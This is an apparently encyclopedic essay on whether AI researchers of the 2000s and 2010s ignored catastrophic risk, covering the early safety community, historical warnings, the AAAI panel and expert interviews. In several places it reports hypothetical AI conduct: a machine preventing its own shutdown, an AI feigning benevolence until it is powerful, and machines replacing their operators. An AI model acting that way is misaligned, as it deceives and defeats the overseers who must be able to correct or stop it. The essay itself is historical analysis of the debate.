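# Did mainstream AI researchers ignore catastrophic risk? The early AI safety community's view and the evidence from the 2010s

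## The claim and the people who made it

AI safety studies how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from doing harm. Part of the field deals with catastrophic risk, the chance that advanced AI causes very large and lasting harm. Writers often call the most extreme cases, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, "existential risk". In the 2000s, much of the writing on catastrophic risk from AI came from one small, mostly online community. Its members thought that people might eventually build machines far more intelligent than themselves, and that such machines could be disastrous unless somebody worked out beforehand how to make them safe. They also complained that AI researchers were pressing ahead without taking the danger seriously.

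During the 2010s, prominent researchers began to discuss the risk in public, laboratories hired safety staff, and donors gave much more money. Whether this means the field had ignored a warning and later accepted it depends on what the complaint was, whom it was about, and whether researchers' beliefs changed as funding increased.

### The early safety community

The community grew out of email lists. The Extropians list, launched in 1991, drew people interested in transhumanism, the idea that humans should use technology to outgrow their biological limits. Muehlhauser (2012), who then ran the Singularity Institute, traces many of the community's later published arguments to discussions on that list in his history *AI Risk & Opportunity*. A second list, SL4 (short for "Shock Level Four"), carried its first message on 6 February 2000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research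 Institute*, and covered topics including superintelligent AI and existential risk.

On 27 July 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer of twenty who was active on these lists, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. It took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2013. MIRI later did more than any other organisation to accuse others of rushing ahead, but by its own account its founders wanted to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and Yudkowsky came to think between 2000 and 2003 that giving such a machine the right values would be a problem in itself. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, the institute's tax filings gave its purpose as creating "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" until 2006. Today MIRI says that its efforts failed and that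 the only reasonable course is to stop AI development until somebody solves the problem.

The community's academic base was the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005. A large donation from the entrepreneur James Martin made it possible (The Decoder, *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate, but his institute couldn't survive academia*). The institute studied threats to humanity in general, including AI. It closed in 2024, and its long-time researcher Anders Sandberg wrote what he called an epitaph for it, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024).

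Two blogs gave the community a wider readership. The economist Robin Hanson started Overcoming Bias in November 2006, and LessWrong, a group blog about reasoning and AI, grew out of the essays that Yudkowsky wrote there. By August 2011 LessWrong had more than 100,000 unique visitors a month, according to the Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011). The institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, drew about 1,000 people.

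These people were mostly outsiders to AI research. Yudkowsky had no university education, Bostrom was a philosopher, and Hanson had left AI jobs at Lockheed and NASA for economics. But Peter Norvig, then a director of research at Google, spoke at the Summit, so at least some senior people in the field had encountered the community and its ideas.

### The field they were judging

In the 2000s, "AI researchers" could mean two different groups. Mainstream AI researchers published at the main AI and machine-learning conferences or worked in established university and company laboratories. AGI researchers were a small, separate subfield that openly aimed at artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine with the full range of human abilities. A remark that AGI researchers were reckless may have been fair, but it is not evidence about the thousands of mainstream researchers.

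Mainstream researchers had reasons to be wary of big predictions. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, guessed in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) that machines able to set off an explosive growth of science would arrive in 1978. He offered the date "for what it is worth" and admitted he might be wrong. Three years later he thought such a machine more likely than not within the twentieth century. Others in the field were at least as hopeful. No such machine appeared, and funders lost patience twice, in the 1970s and again around the end of the 1980s, in slumps known as AI winters. By 2000 most researchers worked on bounded problems such as recognising speech or filtering spam, and many thought talk of human-level machines hurt the field's reputation. This history gave them a reason, good or bad, to treat catastrophic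 risk as something to worry about much later.

In 2012 faster hardware let researchers train much larger neural networks, programs that learn from examples through layers of simple connected units. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden and colleagues, 2023) reproduces estimates that the computing power used to train leading systems doubled about every two years from 1960 to 2010, then about every six months until around 2015. The community had formed its view of the field before this acceleration.

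### Intelligence explosion, Friendly AI and alignment

The fear rests on two easily confused ideas, one about how powerful a machine could become and the other about what it would do with that power.

The idea about power comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one still, and so on, in what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He also thought that if anyone could build a machine of ordinary human ability, spending about twice as much would probably be enough to build an ultraintelligent one. His argument shows that improvement could continue, but not how fast, because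 each step might be harder than the last. Within the early community, Hanson expected a much slower and more gradual change than Yudkowsky did.

An intelligence explosion need not be harmful. Good called the first machine able to start one the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Yudkowsky's early work was about how to meet a similar condition. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) used "Friendly AI" to mean an advanced AI whose design makes it benevolent towards people.

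Much of this work was later called alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. MIRI dates the word to more than a decade after the work began. Alignment differs slightly in scope from Friendly AI, which is by definition good for people. Burden and colleagues call a system aligned if it acts on the values of a particular person or institution, or of humanity as a whole, whether or not those values are good.

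In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) used the example of a bottle factory to show that a machine can do exactly what its program specifies and still ruin the person who wanted it. The factory's program maximises output, and the owner goes bankrupt because the warehouse is full of bottles nobody will buy. Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, from 2003, has the same problem but is far more capable, and it turns the whole Earth into a paperclip factory. The bottle factory's owner can switch the machine off once he notices the problem, but a machine that understands its situation has a reason to prevent that, since it makes no paperclips when it is off.

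### Four claims in one

The complaint that AI researchers were ignoring the danger bundles together at least four claims:

1. Researchers had not thought about catastrophic risk.
2. Those who had thought about it dismissed it.
3. Almost nobody worked on it.
4. Capability research, meaning work that makes AI systems more able as opposed to safer, was racing ahead regardless.

Any of these claims can be true while others are false. Researchers who had never come across the argument could not have dismissed it, so it matters how many were unaware of it and how many dismissed it. Even if every researcher was worried, there could still have been almost no safety work, if there was no money for it or nobody could see where to start.

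A speech recognition researcher in 2005 might have read Good's paper as a student, found the argument sound, and still believed that human-level machines were a century away. She would have said so when asked, and spent her career improving speech recognition. She had thought about the risk, but she did no safety work, so she was part of the reason that almost nobody did, and her papers count as capability research. She dismissed the risk if that means giving the argument no weight in deciding what to work on, but not if it means rejecting the argument. Much of the disagreement about the period seems to me to be about people like her.

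The claim that almost nobody worked on the problem is the easiest to check. The Singularity Institute made it explicitly in its 2011 plan, which described the institute as "the only organization dedicated to mitigating catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence". The plan was written partly for donors, and the description depends on the word "dedicated", since the same plan names the Future of Humanity Institute as a possible partner. A count of organisations also misses any professor who worked on the problem alone.

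The claim that researchers were racing ahead regardless is about both speed and motive. For most of the 2000s, "racing" was closer to a forecast than a description. "Regardless" implies that researchers would have carried on in the same way whatever they believed about the danger. Publication counts cannot show that, so the evidence has to come from what people who believed in the danger chose to do.

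### Warnings from inside the field

Taken literally, the claim that researchers had not thought about the risk had already been false for half a century when it was made. In a 1951 passage quoted by Muehlhauser, Turing, one of the founders of computer science, argued that thinking machines would soon surpass human abilities and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

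Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), published his warning in the journal *Science*. His main concern was speed. A program that learned to play checkers could already beat the person who wrote it after 10 to 20 hours of practice, and its designer no longer followed how it reached its moves. Wiener reasoned that if a machine acts faster than people can understand what it is doing, they may find out too late that they should have switched it off. He concluded that they had better be sure the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. He also reported, forty years before the Singularity Institute existed, that many people had "pooh-poohed the dangers" because they assumed a machine can never do anything its makers did not put into it.

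Good found it "curious" that, outside science fiction, people so seldom discussed how to control an ultraintelligent machine. He cited B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good thought this showed that highly intelligent people can overlook the intelligence explosion. In 1970 he explained that switching off the power might not work, because the machine could recommend its own operators and later replace them with robots. He hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980, and asked for an association to study the matter.

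Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was as central to the field as anyone. In the "Society of Mind" version of his epilogue to Vernor Vinge's *True Names*, Minsky (1984) warned that people who let a machine choose its own means may discover too late that it has misread their wishes, and that people are also unclear about what they want. He wrote that the "ultimate risk" would come with goal-achieving programs that make themselves steadily more powerful, because "the slightest accident of careless design" could lead them to put their goals ahead of ours.

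Four eminent people raised the idea over 33 years, which proves that it was available but not that it was common, and Wiener and Good both thought it was not. Minsky's warning was also easy for colleagues to miss or dismiss, because he put it in the epilogue to a science-fiction story.

Seeing the danger did not necessarily make people want to slow down. Good opened his 1965 paper by stating that human survival depended on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. He thought it might not be extravagant to value one at a "megakeynes", a million times the economist John Maynard Keynes's value to the world, though he conceded that he was unsure whether the value would be positive or negative. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in 1988 that intelligent machines threaten human existence but that people should rush towards them anyway, since only a fast-growing culture can survive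 the plagues and asteroids that will come sooner or later. Both men took the risk seriously and still favoured pressing ahead, so the rest of the field might have moved just as fast even if it had known everything they knew.

### Which evidence bears on which claim

The community's own essays and posts show what it alleged, how strongly, and against which researchers, but not whether the allegation was true. The closest evidence of ignorance and dismissal is what researchers said on panels, in interviews and in public argument. This evidence is detailed, but it comes from people who were selected to speak or chose to speak up. Surveys reach more ordinary researchers and so give some idea of how common each attitude was, but those who answer may differ from those who do not (non-response bias), and a change of wording can change the answers (a framing effect). The large surveys also began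 only in the 2010s, after the community had made its complaint.

Papers, textbooks, conference programmes, budgets and staff numbers are evidence of whether almost nobody worked on the problem, because work leaves records whatever people privately believe. Budgets and staff numbers also allow a comparison between safety work and capability research. The best evidence on the "regardless" claim comes from the laboratories that people founded because they feared the risk, since the founders' belief in the danger is not in doubt and their decisions are on record. Later histories and recollections are relevant to all four claims and may explain why attitudes changed, but the people who wrote them already knew how things had turned out.

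## What the early community wrote about AI researchers

The early community lost confidence in AI researchers between 2001 and 2013. In 2001 the Singularity Institute expected the best researchers to handle the danger themselves. In 2013 its founder, Yudkowsky, expected almost nobody outside his own circle to handle it. He wrote most of the texts in between, some as formal papers and some as blog posts, and was much harsher in the blog posts.

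### Trust in the brightest, 2001

In *Creating Friendly AI*, the institute's first book-length work, Yudkowsky argued against regulating AI, partly because he trusted the people building it. He wrote that safety was already favoured because "the most advanced projects will have the brightest AI researchers", who were also the most likely to solve the problems of Friendly AI. He would rather rely on that than on a review board of "elderly but distinguished scientists". He also predicted that even a project in a great hurry would spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on Friendliness as on the rest of the AI, so a careless rival would gain little by skipping it.

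This trust depended on computers staying fairly slow. Yudkowsky treated building an AI and making it Friendly as separate tasks, each requiring a certain level of skill. He argued that with faster computers, building an AI takes less skill, because crude methods such as simulated evolution start to work, but making it Friendly remains just as hard. As long as only an exceptionally able person can build an AI, that person can probably make it safe too. Once "any good hacker" can build one, safety depends on how many projects know and accept a workable theory of Friendliness. If computing power became extremely plentiful, he thought humanity might survive ten competing leading projects but not a hundred, because any project that neglected safety would finish first. So in 2001 he was already forecasting that capability research would outpace safety research, under conditions that did not yet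 exist.

Yudkowsky found it "amazing" that "even scientists" could work on something for years without thinking through its implications, but he directed more of his criticism at people who had discussed the danger. Nearly all of them proposed ways to restrain an AI, like Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, whereas he wanted an AI that would have no wish to do harm. He was accusing these people of error, not neglect. The institute also planned to "evangelize other projects", which makes sense only if it thought their members could be persuaded.

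### What researchers could respectably discuss

By 2006 Yudkowsky had replaced the book with a chapter on AI and global risk, which he announced as the new standard introduction to Friendly AI. He asked people to redirect their links from the older work to the chapter. Yudkowsky (2006) opened the draft by warning that the greatest danger of AI is that people "conclude too early that they understand it". The chapter came out in 2008 as *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, in a volume that Bostrom co-edited for Oxford University Press.

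Yudkowsky attributed researchers' silence about risk to what their colleagues thought respectable. After the failed predictions of earlier decades, it took some daring to discuss human-level machines openly, and researchers who did were tempted to congratulate themselves and stop there. Talk of machines beyond the human level would seem ridiculous, and talk of precautions against them would be "two levels up" from the daring that people in the field could still admire. He did not doubt researchers' intentions, and assumed that most of them would not want to build an unfriendly AI.

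If he was right, published papers undercount the researchers who had thought about the risk, because those who were embarrassed by the idea would not have published on it.

Some researchers had spoken up. In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed that designers hard-wire superintelligent machines to value expressions of human happiness. Yudkowsky criticised this in the chapter. His standard objection was that a machine that wants smiles may find it easier to cover everything with smiling faces than to make anyone happy. When Hibbard protested, Yudkowsky (2006) replied in *Two draft papers*, an email to four mailing lists, that he had singled Hibbard out from "any number of AI researchers who've made similar mistakes" because Hibbard had published his. So by Yudkowsky's own account, many researchers had considered how such a machine should behave,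 but he thought their answers were wrong.

### AGI researchers in September 2008

In two essays posted two days apart on Overcoming Bias, Yudkowsky made his plainest accusation that AGI researchers were rushing ahead. In *Above-Average AI Scientists* he described a lunch at one of the first AGI conferences with a man who ran a funded AGI project inside a major corporation. "Like nearly everyone in the field of AGI", the man was "rushing forward to write code immediately", without waiting for a theory precise enough to keep an AI stable while it improved itself. The man was also a creationist. Yudkowsky concluded that nobody has to pass any test before starting an AGI project.

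He rated the people at AGI conferences somewhat above the average mainstream scientist but below leading mainstream figures such as Norvig and John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI. He attributed this to selection. In the earliest days, someone like McCarthy would take on human-level AI because nobody knew how hard it was. By 2008 the most capable researchers understood the difficulty and had built their careers on problems they could solve, which left AGI to people who did not understand it. He made exceptions, notably for the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, and he insisted that the rest were neither evil nor dangerous as individuals. He worried that together they could pool their partial successes until they produced an AI, with about as much control over the result as natural selection had over humans.

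All of this concerns a tiny subfield. Yudkowsky mentioned Norvig and McCarthy only to praise them, and did not write about what either thought of the risk. He also warned against extending his judgement to later researchers, because if a breakthrough filled the field with people of Norvig's calibre, they might understand Friendly AI quite differently. The success of neural networks after 2012 drew many very able people towards general AI, so by his own reasoning the essay is a poor guide to them. His evidence was also thin. It came from a few conferences and from his own sense of how intelligent people were, and he admitted that readers without a similar sense could not check his impressions.

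In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky applied the same criticism to himself. He had drawn up proposals for an AI in 1997 and meant to build one. Late in 2002 he realized that the proposals, to the extent they were coherent, would have been lethal. He did not accept his lack of working code as an excuse, since he had "proposed and intended to build the gun". He had noticed the problem of Friendly AI by 2001, when he wrote more than two hundred pages about it, but he still planned to build an AI.

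One reason he gave was his standing among his peers. People in AGI circles respected working code, or at least a promise to write it once they had funding, and anyone who admitted to not being ready lost face. He also thought that the danger had never felt real to him, though he could state it as an argument, much as a teenager who doesn't wear a seat belt can agree that car crashes kill. He suspected that the same was true of other AGI researchers, and that they feared a rival getting there first far more than they feared killing everyone. He prefaced this guess by cautioning that it is "unsafe to say what other people are thinking".

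His confession shows that a person can know the argument thoroughly and press on anyway, but not how common this was. He was also telling the story six years later, to teach a lesson about reasoning. A commenter on the essay, whom another reader addressed as Shane Legg (later a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind), gives a second example. He argued that Friendliness would take longer to solve than the first powerful AGI would take to build, so anyone who did the safety work first would probably lose the race. He added that a theorist with no concrete AGI design to study would miss important things. The other reader answered that there is no point in reaching AGI faster unless the plan leads to a good outcome.

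Legg's comment partly supports Yudkowsky's view, because the thought of rivals clearly influenced Legg. But Legg accepted that there was a problem to solve, and his point about concrete designs is a reason to build first that is unrelated to status or to failing to feel the danger.

### Goertzel asks for the argument

Ben Goertzel was as close to the community as any AGI researcher. He co-edited the proceedings of the first AGI conference, and in 2001 he had called *Creating Friendly AI* the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years. In 2010 he published an essay against what he called the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea", the view that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race. He complained that nobody had written down a clear argument for it. If he was right, AGI researchers who carried on had heard only the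 conclusion, so they were not ignoring an argument.

The institute did publish a short written case in the same year. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) argued that an AI could be deadly without any malice, because it may have other uses for the scarce resources people need to survive. It might also act benevolent until it was powerful, since its makers would otherwise destroy it. The change could be sudden if hardware keeps improving before anyone writes the right software. Whoever writes it could then immediately run many fast copies, and the AI may become superintelligent before anyone has developed adequate safeguards. They concluded that a broad range of designs could cause human extinction. They conceded that nobody could be confident of human-level AI within a few decades, but argued that with so much at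 stake it was best to allow for the possibility.

This is a written argument, but its conclusion is only that many designs could kill everyone. That is a good reason to study the problem, but it does not establish the claim Goertzel was attacking, that an AGI without a proof of safety would very probably kill everyone. The tone is also very different from that of the 2008 essays. Yudkowsky and colleagues invited theoretical computer scientists to work on programs that modify themselves while keeping stable goals, and did not complain about AI researchers. They mentioned racing only as a future danger, in which the competitor most willing to give up safety for speed might win.

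Muehlhauser largely agreed with the complaint about writing. In his 2012 history, he called *Creating Friendly AI* brilliant in many ways but also "disorganized and opaque". He reported that the institute had more peer-reviewed publications forthcoming in 2012 than it had published from 2001 to 2011. The institute had published almost none of its technical research from 2005 to 2007, partly because it feared speeding up AGI, so a mainstream researcher who wanted to judge that work in 2008 could not have read most of it.

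The community had not read much of other people's work either. In January 2006 Yudkowsky wrote that, as far as he could tell, there were "no existing major works to cite" on his subject. Muehlhauser listed more than thirty relevant works that *Creating Friendly AI* could have cited, including papers by Good and the AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Norvig. He also described a "significant communication gap" between the literature on AI risk and a separate one on machine ethics. Since the early 1990s, philosophers and AI researchers in machine ethics had asked how to get ethical behaviour from less powerful machines. They were not working on superintelligence, so their work does little to weaken the claim that almost nobody worked on catastrophic risk, though it is evidence that the field had given some thought to how machines ought to behave.

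Muehlhauser directed his own criticism at an earlier generation. He found it "rather alarming" that the scientists who expected to build AI between the 1950s and the 1970s "didn't show much interest in AI safety", and he thought humanity was lucky that they had underestimated the difficulty. This seems the fairest form of the complaint, because a researcher who expects success within twenty years has much less excuse for ignoring the consequences than one who expects it in a century. The record is incomplete, though, since Muehlhauser also mentioned early discussions at MIT's AI laboratory that nobody recorded. He was more hopeful about his contemporaries, and reported that some of the AGI researchers the community had approached now took safety quite seriously.

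### The conversation of October 2013

In October 2013 Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met three sympathetic critics. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had published a long critique of the institute the year before. Jacob Steinhardt was a young machine-learning researcher. Dario Amodei was a scientist from outside the field who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. The transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), records unusually frank statements of what each of them expected from mainstream researchers.

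Yudkowsky began with the view that civilization "doesn't seem to be handling AI friendliness on its own". He did not particularly expect that to change, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". He had never had much hope of handing safety results to an AGI project thirty years later, because he thought a safe project would have to start with far more concern than he saw in any existing one. Muehlhauser also wanted to start on the technical work because he thought nobody else would. Both men claimed that almost nobody worked on the problem and predicted that this would continue.

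Steinhardt disputed the prediction, arguing that people would want to get an AI's goals right long before AI was superhuman, because they would want systems to do things too complicated to specify by hand. Yudkowsky asked who was working on it. Steinhardt did not know of anyone, and Yudkowsky replied, "I believe that's still going to be true in 30 years."

Steinhardt then offered a partial counterexample: programs that watch an expert drive a car and infer what the expert was trying to achieve. Yudkowsky had not heard of the approach. When he learned that the programmers told the system in advance which types of road surface to distinguish, he thought it much too simple, and it was plainly far from what he wanted. But he was wrong about the thirty years, because by the end of the decade laboratories were paying people to work on how AI systems acquire their goals.

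Karnofsky and Amodei expected academics to change their minds. Karnofsky observed that in many subjects the first people to take a casual look say foolish things, and that people get much smarter once the subject gains some credibility. He wanted MIRI to spend more time with researchers who worked on AI and less with whichever academics happened to pay attention. Amodei had suggested that there might be a moment when people agreed that advanced AI was close and everyone began to take safety seriously. Yudkowsky called this a theory and preferred to assume that what he was seeing would continue.

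They also disagreed about how much of the argument researchers would accept. By then MIRI had set out its case in a post as "five theses", which partly supplied the written argument Goertzel had asked for. One of them, the orthogonality thesis, holds that a highly intelligent machine can have almost any goal, including making paperclips. Another holds that human value is fragile, so a future shaped by slightly wrong values may be worth very little. Muehlhauser's example was an AI that gets everything right except consciousness, and so secures none of the value instead of 99 per cent of it. Together these theses help explain why the community thought catastrophe probable and not merely possible. If most goals are bad for people and near misses are bad too, an AI is safe only if somebody has specified its goals very precisely.

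Yudkowsky thought he probably could not persuade the field of the orthogonality thesis, and was surer that he could not persuade it of the fragility of value. Amodei said he would be surprised if the whole field did not accept that a paperclip maximiser was possible once somebody explained the idea plainly. Yudkowsky replied by describing a conversation at MIT in which a researcher asked why anyone would want an AI's goals to stay fixed, then brought up the idea that AIs are our children and should go their own way. A person can hold that view after hearing the full argument, so it is a better example of dismissal than of ignorance.

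One exchange casts doubt on how closely Yudkowsky followed the field he was judging. A year after the breakthrough that put neural networks at the centre of AI, he remarked that they were still around "but they lost, right?" Steinhardt told him they were "the hottest thing around". Yudkowsky replied that the newer networks were different, because researchers could look inside them and see what categories they formed.

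### Explanations for the neglect

Yudkowsky's argument from selection applies only to AGI researchers, and explains why those who announced AGI projects in 2008 tended to be overconfident. By the same argument, mainstream researchers had understood how hard the problem was, which gave them a reason to leave the danger for later. Selection also affected the community itself, whose members joined its mailing lists because they already found superintelligence plausible.

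The incentive to make systems perform well explains more. Yudkowsky said in the 2013 conversation that AI researchers first look for algorithms that work and only then try to understand them, and that when understanding is hard, they give up and use the algorithm anyway. Steinhardt thought that getting a system to work and understanding it were more closely connected than that, because anyone who builds a system has to understand it well enough to debug it, but he agreed that performance was the main pressure.

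Muehlhauser found that the academics MIRI dealt with responded much better to technical problems than to questions of strategy. Yudkowsky valued one mathematical puzzle, about how a program can trust its successors' proofs, mainly because he could state it precisely enough for other people to work on. He thought the eventual theory might bypass it. Steinhardt guessed that if MIRI did 70 or 80 per cent of the work on a problem and offered the rest as a "free paper", many academics would accept. If he is right, offering academics good problems and money could end their neglect of the risk without changing anyone's estimate of the danger.

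Ordinary products can also create pressure to study machine ethics. Bostrom once asked Yudkowsky to help with a handbook chapter on the subject, which Yudkowsky thought nobody had a pressing reason to study. Yudkowsky used a hypothetical example in which a bank's neural network, forbidden to consider race, rejects applicants based on something that correlates with race. By 2013 he believed that something very similar had actually happened.

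The idea that researchers failed to grasp the stakes is the hardest to test, because it concerns how vividly they felt them. Yudkowsky's confession supports it in one case. The examples of Good, Moravec and Legg count against it as a general explanation, since each recognised the danger and gave reasons for going ahead. In 2013 Yudkowsky added that people who invent schemes for safe AI do not try to break them the way computer security specialists routinely do. Karnofsky replied that people behave this way towards any subject they do not take seriously. Muehlhauser agreed that few had thought about the matter hard enough, and said that this left "almost nobody to engage with". Steinhardt worried instead that Yudkowsky was judging other people's ability by how far they agreed with him on questions he considered settled.

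A reader of *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* wrote more bluntly that AI researchers ignored Yudkowsky because his method was "misguided to the point of silliness and vague to the point of uselessness". This was unkind, but Goertzel's complaint and Muehlhauser's account of the unpublished research both suggest that the charge of vagueness had some merit. Researchers had received rather little that they could evaluate. The community's own explanations mostly blamed the researchers, but vagueness may account for as much of the silence as any of those explanations.

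By 2013 Yudkowsky no longer claimed to know why people were not working on Friendly AI. In a conversation with four others that year, he said he trusted the observation that they were not working on it far more than any explanation. He said that news of a large, secret Friendly AI project at the US National Security Agency would overturn that observation. The community's members were mostly guessing from a distance about what mainstream researchers believed. Of the five people in the conversation, only Steinhardt was a mainstream AI researcher.

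## What AI researchers said in panels and interviews

Some mainstream AI researchers had already put their views in writing while the early safety community was still guessing at what they believed. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main scientific societies. He asked a panel of prominent colleagues to consider the long-run future of AI, including whether people could lose control of it. The panelists were mostly not worried. Later interviews covered a wider range of researchers, many of whom had never heard the argument that AI could be catastrophic in any detail.

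### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

Horvitz chaired the panel with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI lists 25 members, counting the two chairs. They included Andrew Ng; Tom Mitchell, who wrote a standard textbook on machine learning; and Sebastian Thrun, whose team had built Stanley, the robot car that won a desert race in 2005. Nobody from the Singularity Institute or the Future of Humanity Institute was a member.

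The panel's remit covered "the potential for loss of human control of computer-based intelligences". It cited Good's writing on the intelligence explosion and Vinge's on the "singularity", so its members must have known about these ideas.

They worked in three groups. David McAllester, a machine-learning theorist, chaired the group on the pace of progress and on control. Milind Tambe's group covered nearer-term disruptions, and David Waltz's covered ethical and legal questions. After several months of emails and phone calls, 19 of the 25 met at Asilomar in California on 21 and 22 February 2009.

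The AAAI panel's chairs chose to meet at Asilomar partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the safety of recombinant DNA. But in their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) stressed how different the two situations were. The biologists had just learned to modify genetic material and had paused some of their experiments. AI, by contrast, had shown "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and AI scientists openly called the pace somewhat disappointing.

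The chairs recorded "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion" and about any large-scale loss of control. McAllester's group suggested telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and turning attention to shorter-term problems that people could act on. The members also agreed that more research on understanding and verifying how complex computer systems behave would be valuable, to "minimize unexpected outcomes". Some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and technical work on how likely its different versions were.

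These recommendations are somewhat inconsistent. If the likelihood of an intelligence explosion still needed technical study, it was early to reassure the public about it. Perhaps different members made each proposal. Horvitz and Selman also wrote of sharing "the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists in this realm", but they gave very little of it.

The panel's chairs attributed the worry to lay people, futurists and science-fiction writers. They illustrated the utopian side with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the catastrophic side with novels and films about robots that escape control. They did not discuss the community's argument that a machine could be deadly without malice. They came closest when they mentioned research on controlling the behaviour of autonomous systems, which they compared to Asimov's Laws of Robotics. Yudkowsky had rejected that approach in 2001. The panel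 considered how powerful machines might become, but its chairs gave no indication that it considered the community's reasons for expecting such machines to be dangerous.

The panel members supported preparing early for some threats. They discussed computer viruses that might one day use machine learning to study their victims, and they favoured research on defences "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts". They applied that reasoning to criminals and hostile governments, but only weakly to machines that nobody could control.

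McAllester disagreed with his own group's reassurance. He later told a LessWrong reader by email that many people had supported the wording, but that he personally thought an "AI chain reaction" within a few decades "should not be dismissed". He added, "I am trying my very hardest to make it happen." Like Good and Moravec before him, he took the idea more seriously than his colleagues did and wanted to go faster. Horvitz told an interviewer that there had been "a mix of views" and that his own feelings were mixed too, though he said that expecting a virtual receptionist to lead to a machine that takes over the world was like expecting a kite to evolve into a 747.

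The panel reached few people directly. Six members presented its work in a one-hour session at a large AI conference in July 2009, according to the conference programme, IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009). Ten days later the *New York Times* covered the panel under the headline "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man", nearly the opposite of what the chairs reported. There was still no final report when the interim report reappeared as a book chapter, Horvitz and Selman's *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (2012). In a comment printed with the chapter, the AI researcher Itamar Arel attributed the panel's outlook to disappointment that a breakthrough had not come. He thought a breakthrough might come fairly soon, and that dismissing the more extreme scenarios could prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions".

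### Kruel's emails to experts

In 2011 Alexander Kruel, a LessWrong user who posted as XiXiDu, began emailing experts to find out how much academics knew about AI risks and what they thought of them. The research group AI Impacts counts 37 interviewees in its summary, *Kruel AI Interviews*, and thinks he probably finished the interviews in 2012.

In the first version of his questions, Kruel asked researchers what probability they assigned to "the possibility of human extinction as a result of badly done AI", and defined "badly done" as "AGI capable of self-modification that is not provably non-dangerous". He was asking for a conditional probability, the chance of extinction if somebody builds such a machine. A respondent who thought there was a 50 per cent chance that somebody would build one, and a 2 per cent chance that it would then kill everyone, should have answered 2 per cent, although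 the overall risk would be 1 per cent.

The answers covered almost the whole possible range:

| Respondent | Answer |
|---|---|
| Pat Hayes | "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous." |
| Nils Nilsson | 0.01 per cent during this century |
| Tim Finin | 0.1 per cent |
| Brandon Rohrer | Below 1 per cent |
| Peter Gacs | Near 1 per cent |
| Shane Legg | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" within a year of roughly human-level AI |
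| Donald Loveland | "Ultimately 95%", though not from AI alone |
| Michael Dyer | 100 per cent for loss of human dominance; extinction unless "our robot masters" keep some people |

AI Impacts noted that most respondents found extinction implausible. Those who gave the highest figures were not necessarily alarmed. Loveland, a specialist in automated theorem proving, expected artificial minds to replace humans eventually as a natural step in evolution, but thought people were safe from an AI takeover this century. Dyer, who worked on language understanding, argued that any civilisation that survives long enough will build synthetic minds, because biological creatures are badly suited to space travel.

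Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, rated the chance of AI wiping people out as "Low for the next few months" in Kruel's *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*. He was presumably joking, but the first version of the question did lack a time limit. Kruel added "within 100 years" after another respondent, Kevin Korb, pointed out that humans are certain to become extinct eventually.

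Abram Demski, then a doctoral student, explained his estimate by describing a disaster that required five things and giving each a probability. The machine would have to form long-term goals of its own (0.1), escape the influence of human society (0.1), find spare computing power on the internet (0.9), have a goal that implied human extinction (0.5), and have no equally capable rivals (0.1). Multiplying these gives 0.00045, which he rounded up to 0.001 to allow for other routes to extinction. His first published answer was ten times smaller, until a reader noticed that he had multiplied by an extra 0.1. Demski also suspected that the method itself was flawed, because anyone looking for conditions that a disaster requires can keep adding them, and each one lowers the result. He had discussed the danger with Yudkowsky by phone and wondered whether he was still trying to argue himself out of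 it.

#### Why the median date was 2035

Kruel also asked when AI would be roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. Twenty people gave a full set of dates. Their median answers were 2025 for a 10 per cent chance, 2035 for 50 per cent and 2070 for 90 per cent.

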